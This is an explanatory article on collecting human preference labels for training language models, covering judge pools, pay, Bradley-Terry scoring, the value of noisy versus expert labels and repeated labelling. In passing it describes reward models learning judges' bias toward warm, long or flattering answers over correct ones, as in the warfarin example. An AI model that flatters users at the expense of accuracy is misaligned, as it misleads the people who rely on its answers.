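# Data quality and data quantity in human preference collection: domain experts, lay judges and interface design

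## How human preferences are collected, and what counts as quality

Human preference collection means asking people which of two answers from an AI system is better and recording their choices. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) rely on it because it is hard to write rules that define a good answer, while most people can choose between two. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a developer adjusts a model to produce more of what people preferred. RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

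The people who give these judgements differ in what they know and what they charge. A developer with a fixed budget can pay a few physicians to judge medical answers, pay many more people without medical training, or ask its own users to judge for free. Which option produces the best model depends on how often each group is wrong and whether its mistakes cancel out. The interface also affects how many people respond and how well they judge.

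### From a prompt to a label, and from a label to its uses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. The model generates two answers. Answer A is a warm, fluent assurance that ordinary doses are fine. Answer B is shorter and contains a correct warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A judge reads both and clicks on one. This task is a preference comparison, and the record of one judge's choice on one pair is a label.

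The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes screens that let judges choose only A or B, screens that also allow a tie, and five-point scales running from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint and so does not allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a plain A-or-B choice before training, so most of this detail goes unused. In a long conversation, the judge may choose between answers at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen one.

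The commonest use of the labels is to train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose B has a score of 1.5 and A has a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives B a probability of about 73% of being preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give about 73%.

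Training changes the scores so that the choices people actually made become more probable. For each label, the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. If the scores give B a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 when the judge picks B and 1.31 when A's manner wins the judge over. Each label also pushes the gap between the scores in proportion to one minus the probability of the observed choice, so a click on B widens the gap with a weight of 0.27 and a click on A narrows it with a weight of 0.73. These pushes balance when 73% of clicks go to B. The formula therefore sensibly allows for some disagreement, but it has no term for the reason behind it, so a judge who picks A after misreading the answers has the same effect on the scores as one who really prefers A.

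Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without human help, and the developer uses those scores to train the chatbot further.

The same formula turns votes into a ranking of models when each model, rather than each answer, gets a score. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where anyone can compare unnamed models, collects such votes, including ties. Developers also use human labels to check an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. They run the judge on pairs that people have already judged and count how often the verdicts match. Lambert puts the cost of an AI verdict in 2026 at under a cent, compared with a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten, for a human preference, so developers have good reason to find out where AI verdicts are reliable.

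### Who the judges are, and what they cost

Paid crowdworkers sign up on a website to do small tasks, mostly without special knowledge of the subject. Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known source of these workers for two decades. Customers set the pay, and workers typically earned a few cents per task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Amazon charged customers a 20% fee on top of that pay, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page. It closed the service permanently on 30 September 2026. By then, AI developers had largely moved to vendors that supply vetted workers, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026).

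Crowds are still used. Prolific, a British platform, offers customers more than 200,000 participants and over 300 filters for selecting them by background, occupation or record on the site. It sets a minimum hourly rate and calculates hourly pay from the median time participants actually took, so a customer cannot pay less than the minimum by understating how long a task takes.

Domain experts have training or professional experience in the subject of the prompt, and companies recruit them much as an employer would. At Mercor, a San Francisco firm that places professionals with AI developers, applicants submit a form and are interviewed about their field by an AI system, and staff then review the result. Angelo (2026) described this process in the Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* and found average pay of $86 an hour on Mercor's website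 in January. By September the company's stated average was $111, according to the Swedish business site article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS, 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put demand at three to four times what the firm can supply. Lambert notes that buyers must book labelling in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

Unpaid users give opinions while using a product for their own purposes. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side. Other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which don't produce comparisons because the user sees only one answer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. The developer pays no wages for these labels, but it still pays to generate the extra answer and run the service, and it gives up control over who gives feedback and what they ask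 about.

Hourly pay for the paid groups ranges from $8 to $400. The figures below come from Prolific, Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), which draws on job listings, and three news reports: the Dagens PS article, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026), and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

| Judges | US dollars per hour | Kind of figure |
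|---|---|---|
| Participants on Prolific | 8 minimum, 12 recommended | Platform rule, Prolific |
| Entry-level workers, including general preference raters | 12–25 | Estimate from listings, Mercor |
| Workers with some subject or language skill | 25–53 | Estimate from listings, Mercor |
| Credentialed or long-experienced experts | 75–200 or more | Estimate from listings, Mercor |
| Lawyers on Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised, Dagens PS |
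| Doctors on Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised, Dagens PS |
| Dermatologists, one project | up to 250 | Advertised, Mint |
| Software engineers | up to 120 | Advertised, PYMNTS |
| Condensed-matter physicists | 170 | Advertised, PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | 400 | Advertised, PYMNTS |

The advertised rates may overstate what experts earn. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a mathematics student who worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, at an advertised $50 an hour. Half of his tasks were reviews of other people's work at $25, the two-hour onboarding was unpaid, and he earned nothing for a question that the model solved too quickly. This is one person's account, but Dagens PS relays similar complaints, including a Finnish broadcaster's report that one recruiter promised €26 an hour while workers described pay as low as €3. Much of this expert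 work also consists of writing hard problems or grading against a checklist, so the hourly rates are only a rough guide to what an expert's comparison costs.

These figures are also wages, and the buyer pays more. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Prolific charges corporate customers a fee of 42.8% on top of the participant's pay, and estimates that 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue reaches its contractors. Buyers also pay for labels they discard, which raises the cost of each usable label. In Lambert's example contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks while both sides are still adjusting the instructions, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches.

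### Four meanings of quality

Whether B is the better answer about warfarin is a matter of fact that a developer can check in a pharmacist's reference book. For questions like this, a judge's accuracy, $q$, is the share of their labels that match the target label, the one a fully informed judge would give. The error rate is $e = 1 - q$. Accuracy is probably what most people mean by quality, but it is awkward to measure because a developer who already had the right answers would have little need to buy labels. In practice, developers check judges on a small set of pairs with known answers and hope they are about as accurate on the rest.

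Agreement between judges is much easier to measure, since it needs no answer key. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, which is one half when each judge picks each side half the time. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

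Judges can agree perfectly and still be inaccurate. If two judges label 100 pairs of medical answers and both always pick the longer answer, they agree on every pair and their kappa is 1. But if the longer answer is correct in only 40 pairs, each judge is 40% accurate, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Two nurses who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on only 68% of pairs (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong), so their kappa is 0.36. A buyer who chose between these teams by agreement would hire the first, although it is half as accurate.

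The judges who favored longer answers made a shared error, meaning one that many judges make in the same direction, so hiring more judges like them would not remove it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. That may well hold as a comparison between the two, but it understates how biased people are, since Lambert's own list of problems in human data includes a bias toward long answers and flattery.

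Consistency is whether a judge gives the same pair the same label at different times. A buyer can check this by slipping repeated pairs into the work. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course by survey researchers, cite a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues in which the order of items changed the labels people gave. They list three ways this can happen: the previous item can pull a judgement towards itself, it can push the judgement away, or quality can fall as people tire over a session. They recommend giving each judge the items in a different random order. This keeps order effects from distorting the same items every time, though it doesn't make individual judges more consistent. Consistent labels also aren't necessarily accurate, since a judge who always picks the longer answer is consistent too.

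A bedtime story or a letter of condolence can't be checked against a reference book, so quality means how faithfully the judgments reflect the tastes of the people the system will serve. The composition of the annotator pool (the group from which the judges come) therefore affects the measurement. Eckman and colleagues cite findings that crowdworkers are younger, more educated and lower in income than the general population. They also give an example of why a majority vote doesn't settle what is right: a mostly straight pool might rate a set of anti-gay tweets as safe, though the tweets harm the people they target. For niche tasks, they add, expertise matters more than representativeness.

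Payment further complicates fidelity because paid judges are given a client's written instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether these judges follow the instructions or their own values, and whether the preferences people express at work carry over to users at home.

### Three things called expertise

Scale AI advertises "millions of experts", and its finance specialists' tasks include ranking model answers. With so many people included, it is unclear what "expert" means. The word can refer to domain knowledge, training in the labelling task, or the care someone takes, and a person may have one without the others.

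Prolific sells subject knowledge and evaluation skill separately. Its "Domain Experts" have passed checks in a subject such as healthcare or programming, and its "AI Taskers" have passed checks of their skill at AI training and evaluation tasks. A cardiologist on her first day of judging will know which answer about warfarin is correct, but she may not know how the client wants her to weigh a correct but curt answer against a helpful one with a small slip, and she may favour the reply she would give to a colleague. A crowdworker who has made a thousand comparisons has the opposite strengths. Judges often get little training in how to compare answers. Eckman and colleagues describe a common practice in which judges receive a PDF of instructions and start work immediately, with checks only after the data is in. They recommend that judges first pass a test on items with known answers, and that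 the buyer monitor agreement during the work.

A credential doesn't guarantee that an annotator will work carefully. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a company spokeswoman said it had caught some doing so, according to a story in Mint. TechRadar cites a 2023 Swiss study in which 46% of surveyed crowdworkers had relied on AI systems for their tasks. When this goes undetected, the buyer pays human wages for labels produced by AI.

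Experts have usually gone through stricter screening than a crowd and earned more per hour, and they may have spent longer on each pair. When experts outperform a crowd in a comparison, these differences may be the reason, rather than their knowledge. This matters for a budget because a developer can give lay judges (people without special knowledge of the subject) better instructions and more time for far less than it costs to hire doctors.

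### One thousand dollars, spent on either pool

Suppose a developer has $1,000 for labels on medical answers, and each comparison takes five minutes. Lay judges on Prolific, paid the recommended $12 an hour, cost about $17 an hour including the corporate fee. The budget buys 58 hours of their time, or about 700 labels at $1.43 each. If physicians are paid Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, which is near the bottom of its advertised range for doctors, and 65% of the buyer's money reaches the contractor, an hour costs about $171. The budget then buys just under six hours, or 70 labels at about $14 each.

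That ten-to-one ratio is sensitive to pay and labeling time. If the physicians cost $250 an hour, their 70 labels drop to 31. If the lay judges need ten minutes per label because they have to look things up, their 700 drop to 350.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lay judge is right on 70% of these pairs and a physician on 90%. The developer can have 490 correct and 210 incorrect labels from lay judges, or 63 correct and 7 incorrect labels from physicians. How much a label is worth at a given error rate takes a separate calculation, but the pattern of the 210 mistakes also matters. If they are scattered, the 490 correct labels outweigh them in training. If most come from one habit, such as preferring the warm and fluent answer about ibuprofen, the reward model will learn that habit, and 7,000 labels from the same pool would only reinforce it. If the judges were comparing bedtime stories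 instead of answers about drug interactions, physicians would not have this advantage in accuracy, and the developer would be paying ten times as much per label to collect the preferences of a few doctors.

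## How many cheap judgements equal one good one

If judges err independently, the 700 lay labels in the $1,000 example provide about two and a half times as much information as the 70 physician labels, because one physician label is as informative as four lay labels but costs ten times as much.

The figure of four changes quickly with the error rates, and it applies only when each label goes to a new pair of answers. Putting several labels on the same pair is usually less useful than spreading them over new pairs. The exceptions are mostly cases where the developer wants to know how opinion divides or where new pairs are expensive.

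### The price of a random error

Suppose the developer has an old and a new version of a medical chatbot and wants to know which gives better answers. Judges compare one answer from each version on many different prompts. A perfect judge would prefer the new version on a share $p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$ of the prompts, where $\delta$ is the new version's lead over an even split. If the new version is better on 55% of prompts, $\delta$ is 0.05.

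A judge with error rate $e$ picks the new version when it is better and the judge is right, and also when it is worse and the judge is wrong. The share of labels that favour the new version is then

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\delta$$

An error rate of $e$ therefore multiplies the lead by $1-2e$. Physicians with an error rate of 0.10 would prefer the new version 54% of the time, and lay judges with an error rate of 0.30 would prefer it 52% of the time. At an error rate of 0.50, the labels are random and the lead disappears.

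A smaller lead takes more labels to detect, because the share in any sample also moves by chance. When the two versions are nearly equal, the typical size of that movement in $n$ labels (the standard error) is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the lead to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2\,\delta^2}$$

With a lead of five points, that comes to 400 labels from a perfect judge, 625 from physicians or 2,500 from lay judges. The number depends on the error rate $e$ only through the factor $(1-2e)^2$, so a label from a judge with that error rate is worth $(1-2e)^2$ times as much as one from a perfect judge.

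| Error rate | Share of the lead that remains | Value of a label (perfect = 1) | Labels that equal one from a judge with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 64 |

An expert with a 10% error rate is therefore better value than lay judges with a 30% error rate only if an expert label costs less than four times as much. In the $1,000 example, the 700 lay labels are worth 112 perfect ones and the 70 physician labels are worth 45. If the lay judges need ten minutes per label, the budget buys half as many lay labels, but these are still worth 56 perfect ones. With 700 labels, the lay judges fall behind if their accuracy drops below about 63%. At 55% accuracy, their 700 labels are worth only seven perfect ones, so physicians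 are much better value even at ten times the price per label.

Because of the square, reducing the error rate by the same amount raises the value of a label proportionally more for weak judges than for strong ones. Cutting the lay judges' error rate from 40% to 30% quadruples the value of each label, while cutting the physicians' from 10% to zero would raise the value of theirs by just over half.

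The developer may not know the error rate well enough to use the table with much confidence. Suppose lay judges get 35 of 50 test pairs right, or 70%. With so small a test, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and one physician label could equal anywhere from 1.5 to 30 lay labels. A test on 500 pairs narrows that to about three to six lay labels. A developer about to spend a large budget on labels should probably pay for the longer test first.

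Some experimental evidence supports the idea that collecting more labels compensates for random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them differed from the choice implied by the true scores. As the number of comparisons grew, results improved along the same curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels follow this curve only at larger numbers of comparisons.

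### Why the rate is exact only for evenly matched answers

The derivation treats the chance movement as equally large for every judge, which is true only when the two sides win about equally often. In general, a label's value relative to a perfect one is

$$v = (1-2e)^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{p'(1-p')}$$

The fraction on the right equals 1 when $p$ is one half and is smaller everywhere else. Suppose the new version is better on 90% of prompts. A perfect judge then picks it 90% of the time, and the variance of the labels, $p(1-p)$, is 0.09. Lay judges pick it 66% of the time, and their errors raise the variance to 0.22. A lay label is now worth 0.06 of a perfect one and a physician label 0.39, so one physician label is worth about six lay labels. With these error rates, the ratio is lowest, at four, when $p$ is one half, and it approaches 9.3 as $p$ nears 100%.

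This matters most to a developer who wants to know how large the lead is. A developer who only wants to know which version is better can tolerate the lay judges' errors here, because with about 35 of their labels, 66% is already two standard errors above an even split.

The error rate also changes from pair to pair. Most people can tell a good answer from a terrible one, and they make more mistakes when the answers are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses simulated judges whose accuracy on a pair rises with the gap between the two answers' true scores:

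$$q(\Delta r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,|\Delta r|}}$$

In this formula, the $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and $\beta$ sets how reliably the judge picks the better option. As $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 10, the average error rate fell from 38% to 5%, a range the paper describes as realistic for human annotators.

Average accuracy can therefore mislead a developer. Lay judges who are right on 70% of pairs overall might be right on 90% of the easy half and guess on the hard half. Their labels would then contain no information about the hard half, however many the developer bought. If physicians are right on 85% of those hard pairs, the developer needs physicians for them. It makes sense to measure accuracy on the pairs the developer cares about, which are often close because two versions of one chatbot tend to give similar answers.

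### Nine votes on one item

So far each label has gone to a new pair. The developer could instead show one pair to several judges and keep the majority's choice. If $m$ judges (an odd number, to avoid ties) are each right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$M_m(q) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{m-k}$$

When lay judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, a vote of five 83.7%, and a vote of seven 87.4%. Matching one physician who is right 90% of the time takes nine lay judges if they all label the same pair, compared with four if their labels are spread over different pairs. When lay judges are right 55% of the time, it takes about 160 on the same pair, compared with 64 spread over different pairs.

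The vote is inefficient because it discards the size of the majority. A 5–4 split and a 9–0 split produce the same label, although the 9–0 split is much stronger evidence. By the exchange rate, nine lay labels are worth 1.44 perfect labels if each is on a new pair, but 0.64 if all nine are on the same pair and merged into one label with 90% accuracy.

Some jobs require every label to be right. In an answer key for testing judges, for example, a wrong label would penalise the judges who got that pair right. At the prices in the $1,000 example, nine lay labels cost about $13 and one physician label about $14, so using a physician for an answer key costs only slightly more per pair.

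### One label per item for choosing between two systems

Developers often use human labels to choose between two automatic systems, such as two AI judges. They usually collect several labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that this wastes money under fairly general conditions. Their result is about binary classifiers, programs that give one of two possible answers. An AI judge that must pick A or B is a binary classifier, and so is a reward model when the developer only looks at which answer it scores higher.

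In this set-up, one classifier is more accurate than the other by a margin $\epsilon$. The tester has a fixed number of labels and chooses how many to collect per item, $m$. The tester then takes the majority label for each item and picks the classifier that matches more of these majority labels. With 1,500 labels, the tester could label 1,500 items once each or 500 items three times each.

Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the result. Such an item counts +1 if the label sides with the better classifier and −1 if it sides with the worse one, and all other items count 0. The average of these scores is the measured gap in accuracy, and its expected value is

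$$(2q-1)\,\epsilon$$

Since $q = 1-e$, this is the same shrinkage as before. With a margin of 10 points and labels that are 70% accurate, the tester can expect to measure a gap of 4 points. Collecting three labels per item raises label accuracy to 78.4% and the expected gap to 5.7 points, but the same number of labels then covers only a third as many items.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows why the larger gap doesn't make up for the lost items. It says that the probability of picking the wrong classifier is at most $e^{-n g^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of items, $g$ is the expected gap, and $e$ is again the mathematical constant. Dividing the number of items by $m$ therefore improves the bound only if the gap grows by more than $\sqrt{m}$. Single labels have the better bound whenever

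$$\sqrt{m} > \frac{2M_m(q)-1}{2q-1}$$

For three labels, the right side is $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which is 1.42 at 70% accuracy and never more than 1.5, while $\sqrt{3}$ is about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that the inequality also holds for every larger panel.

This still compares only two upper limits, and the true probabilities could be in a different order. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best once the budget is large enough, using Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which a rare failure becomes less likely as a sample grows. They believe the result holds for every budget, and they tested this by computer on almost five billion combinations. They varied the accuracy of the labels and classifiers from 50% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, used between 1 and 1,001 items, and compared single labels with panels of three and eleven. As long as label errors did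 not favour the worse classifier, single labels did worse only where both methods were virtually certain to succeed and the difference was at most about one part in a trillion. They attributed these differences to rounding.

With 1,500 single labels that are 75% accurate, their bound lets a tester pick the best of more than 17 models with at most a 5% chance of error, if the best one leads by 10 points. With panels of three, the same formula gives about three models.

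The result has exceptions, and some of them matter for preference data:

- Label errors may favour the worse classifier. If it was trained on part of the test set, mistakes included, it will match labels that are wrong. The measured gap can then turn negative, and more single labels would make the wrong choice more certain. A majority vote helps by removing some of the wrong labels. Even so, single labels did better in two thirds of the combinations where errors leaned this way.
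- Label accuracy may vary much more on items where only the worse classifier is right, which can favour a majority vote.
- New items may be expensive. By the exchange rate, three labels per item start to beat one at 70% accuracy when a new item costs about as much as a label. Generating two more chatbot answers usually costs less than that, but a hard problem written by a specialist costs far more than a lay label.
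- The developer may want to know a system's accuracy and not just which system is better. Measured against labels that are 70% accurate, a perfect classifier would appear to be 70% accurate.

The proof also doesn't cover items with more than two possible labels, so it doesn't apply directly to a screen that allows ties. Dorner and Hardt suggest that buying two labels and adding a third only if they differ might do better than a fixed panel. It does, but by the exchange rate it is still worth at most 90% as much as the same number of single labels.

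Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't support hiring lay judges instead of experts, although their subtitle begins "Quantity Beats Quality". It compares repeated labels with single labels from one pool, in which every judge has the same expected accuracy, so it can't show whether a more accurate pool is worth a higher price. They also define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd would give. If most lay judges prefer the fluent but wrong answer about warfarin, a developer who applies the theorem will be looking for the classifier that best reproduces their mistake. Dorner and Hardt recommend buying several labels for each item in a small first sample, to find problems with the instructions and the choice of judges, and suggest sending items to people with relevant expertise where necessary.

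### When the spread of opinion matters

If 60% of readers prefer one of two bedtime stories, the other 40% aren't wrong, and a developer may want a system that reflects the split. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a fixed number of ratings is better used on more items or on more raters per item, and concluded that reliable comparisons often need more than ten raters per item.

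They worked with a simulator, which they set out in the 2025 preprint of *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted it to five sets of real ratings:

- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters;
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters judged for safety;
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness;
- answers to two separate questions about 2,000 job-related tweets, with five raters per tweet.

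Each simulated item has its own split of opinion. Model A draws its answers from the same split as the human raters, so it imitates them perfectly. Model B draws between 10% and 40% of its answers from random noise. Model A is better by construction, and a sound test should detect that. The researchers tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and simulated each combination 1,000 times. They looked for the combination with the fewest total ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05, meaning a result this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

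For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one way of scoring the models, and the design that succeeded with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Based on this, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items help most when the score is how often a model matches the majority, and more raters help most when it compares the whole spread of opinion. They consider the usual one to five raters per item often too few. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common scores.

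Measuring a spread of opinion takes many raters. Suppose 60% of people find one comment toxic and 90% find another toxic. The majority would label both toxic, and a single rater will probably give both the same label. With five raters, the estimate of the 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the comments reliably. With 100 raters, the standard error falls to 5 points.

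The simulations also differ from Dorner and Hardt's set-up in a way that favours repetition. The simulated models answer each item as many times as there are raters, and their answers vary. Model A imitates people perfectly, but if 70% of people call a comment toxic, one answer from the model and one from a person will match only 58% of the time. Repetition therefore averages out the model's variation as well as the raters'. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers always give the same answer to the same item. Testing a reward model is closer to their set-up, because a reward model's score for a given answer is normally fixed.

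A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled the real ratings instead of simulating opinions. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect a model with 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total. "Spread of opinion" is the average difference between the model's distribution of answers and the raters'.

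| Dataset | What the score compares | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Majority choice | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity | Spread of opinion | 1,000 | 20 |
| D3code | Majority choice | 10,000 | 100 |
| D3code | Spread of opinion | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES | Majority choice | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Spread of opinion | 1,000 | 100 |

Korn and Welty advise adding items when scoring against the majority. This fits Toxicity, where one rater per item was best, but not DICES or D3code, so it is hard to give one number of raters per item for all preference data. Google Research has published the simulator from *Forest vs Tree*, which a developer with some pilot ratings can use to look for a suitable number before buying the rest.

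The follow-up also tracked who gave each rating. In the Toxicity data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored this, 500 ratings were enough to score models against the majority. When they kept each batch together, they needed 2,500. A strict rater is strict on all 20 comments, so those 20 ratings contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. The exchange rate assumes independent errors, so it doesn't account for this effect or for mistakes that judges share.

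A pass-or-fail decision can require fewer items than a precise score. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI judge can stand in for human annotators. On 20 datasets, AI judges that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100. The underlying score needed more items to settle, especially where people disagreed a lot, though it moved by at most 0.05 between 200 and 300 items.

### Repeated labels in training

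Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that repeating judgements to clean noisy labels before training can help a great deal, and that the best number of repeats rises with the noise. The need for cleaning isn't obvious, because the model itself can average over noisy labels during training.

Their first experiment resembles a preference comparison. A neural network is given two poker hands and the first three shared cards, and predicts which hand is more likely to win. The label comes from dealing the last two cards at random. In one example, a queen and a jack beat a pair of sevens 67% of the time, so a single deal gives the wrong label about one time in three. The researchers could deal again for the same hands or move on to new ones, and each deal used the same amount of the budget. Networks trained with few deals per example improved faster at first but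 reached a lower peak, while very large numbers of deals per example wasted the budget.

They then used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and replaced a known share of the labels with random wrong ones. They tried fixed numbers of labels per image from 1 to 99 and ranked them mainly by the highest accuracy the network reached. Five labels per image ranked first when 20% or 40% of labels were wrong, though three came close at 20%. Eleven ranked first at 60% and fifteen at 80%, where networks trained with one or three labels per image learned nothing.

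The MNIST numbers don't transfer directly to A-or-B choices. With ten digits, wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so two matching labels are very likely to be right. At 20% noise, the chance that two labels agree on the same wrong digit is about 0.4%, compared with 4% when there are only two options. An 80% error rate also has a different effect with two options, because the majority would be reliably wrong. And since MNIST has only 60,000 training images while the longest runs used over 60 million labels, collecting one label at a time mostly gave the network the same images again with newly drawn labels.

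The poker result is harder to dismiss, because there were two options and a huge supply of new hands. The training method may explain it. Bertram and colleagues deliberately took no other measures against noise and kept a network design that had worked on clean data. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) introduced an algorithm designed for noisy crowd labels, and found that labelling many examples once worked better as long as the workers' quality was above a threshold. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared labelling 12,000 examples once with labelling 4,000 examples three times. According to Dorner and Hardt's summary, single labels did better at realistic noise levels when the model was a modern language model. They also cite an older study in which repeated labels did better, but it used decision trees and very noisy labels.

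A developer who trains a language model on A-or-B choices and has plenty of prompts should therefore probably start with one label per pair. Repeated labels become more worthwhile as judges' accuracy approaches 50% or prompts run out, and the number of repeats can vary between pairs. In one MNIST experiment, Bertram and colleagues kept requesting labels for an image until a statistical test showed that the answers were not evenly spread over the digits. At 20% noise this took three labels per image on average, and the network reached 99.3% accuracy after 15 million labels, compared with 63 million for a fixed five per image. At 60% and 80% noise the method lost its advantage. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that this happened because the number of labels varied too widely between images.

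## Mistakes that more votes do not remove

A physician label equals four lay labels only if lay judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that lay judges tend to prefer warm answers, and that a developer's new chatbot is warmer than the old one but slightly less accurate. A perfect judge would prefer the new version on 48% of prompts, but lay judges pick it on 53%. Collecting more votes then makes the developer more likely to choose the wrong version. With 100 votes, the developer has about a 27% chance of correctly keeping the old version, because a small sample can favor it by luck. With 1,000 votes the chance is about 3%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero.

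### The budget at which experts overtake lay judges

Call the true share of prompts on which the new version is better $p$, and the share of $n$ labels that favour it $\hat p$. The shared error $b$ is the gap between the true share and the share a pool would report after an unlimited number of labels. In the example it is 0.05. An estimate from $n$ labels misses the truth by $b$ plus a chance deviation, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one label. The average squared miss is then

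$$E\left[(\hat p - p)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

because the product of $b$ and the chance deviation averages out to zero.

More labels shrink only the second term. For an A-or-B choice, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, and it is close to that when the two versions are evenly matched. With $b = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the two terms are equal at 100 labels, and beyond that the shared error is larger. One hundred labels from unbiased judges would have a squared error of 0.0025, which these lay judges could match only with an infinite number of labels.

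Now let a lay label cost $c_L$ and an expert label $c_E$, and assume for the moment that experts have no shared error. A budget $B$ buys $B/c_L$ lay labels or $B/c_E$ expert labels. Experts give the smaller squared error when

$$\frac{\sigma^2 c_E}{B} < b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 c_L}{B}$$

which rearranges to

$$B > \frac{\sigma^2 (c_E - c_L)}{b^2}$$

If an expert label costs $20 and a lay label costs $1, with a variance of 0.25 and a shared error of 0.05 among the lay judges, the crossover budget is 0.25 × 19 / 0.0025, or $1,900. That buys 95 expert labels or 1,900 lay labels, and the typical error is about 5.1 percentage points either way. With $500, the lay judges do better, with a typical error of 5.5 points against 10 for the experts. With $10,000, the experts' error falls to 2.2 points, while the lay judges' is still 5.0.

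| Shared error of the lay judges | Budget at which experts overtake | Expert labels it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $47,500 | 2,375 |
| 2 points | $11,875 | 594 |
| 5 points | $1,900 | 95 |
| 10 points | $475 | 24 |
| 20 points | $119 | 6 |

Experts can share an error too. If theirs is $b_E$, the $b^2$ in the crossover formula becomes $b^2 - b_E^2$. An expert error of three points raises the crossover from $1,900 to about $2,970. If the experts' shared error is as large as the lay judges', the experts never overtake them. The formula also leaves out independent mistakes, which shrink the better version's lead but, unlike a shared error, can't put the worse version ahead.

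The size of $b$ is hard to measure. A result of 53% looks the same whether the new version is better or merely warmer, so the developer has to test the judges on pairs with known answers. Detecting a five-point shared error takes about 400 such pairs with one lay label on each. If experts supply the answers at $20 a pair, the test costs $8,000, more than four times the crossover budget. The test is worth paying for if the developer will reuse the pool of judges, but for a single comparison, hiring the experts is cheaper.

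### What misleads judges

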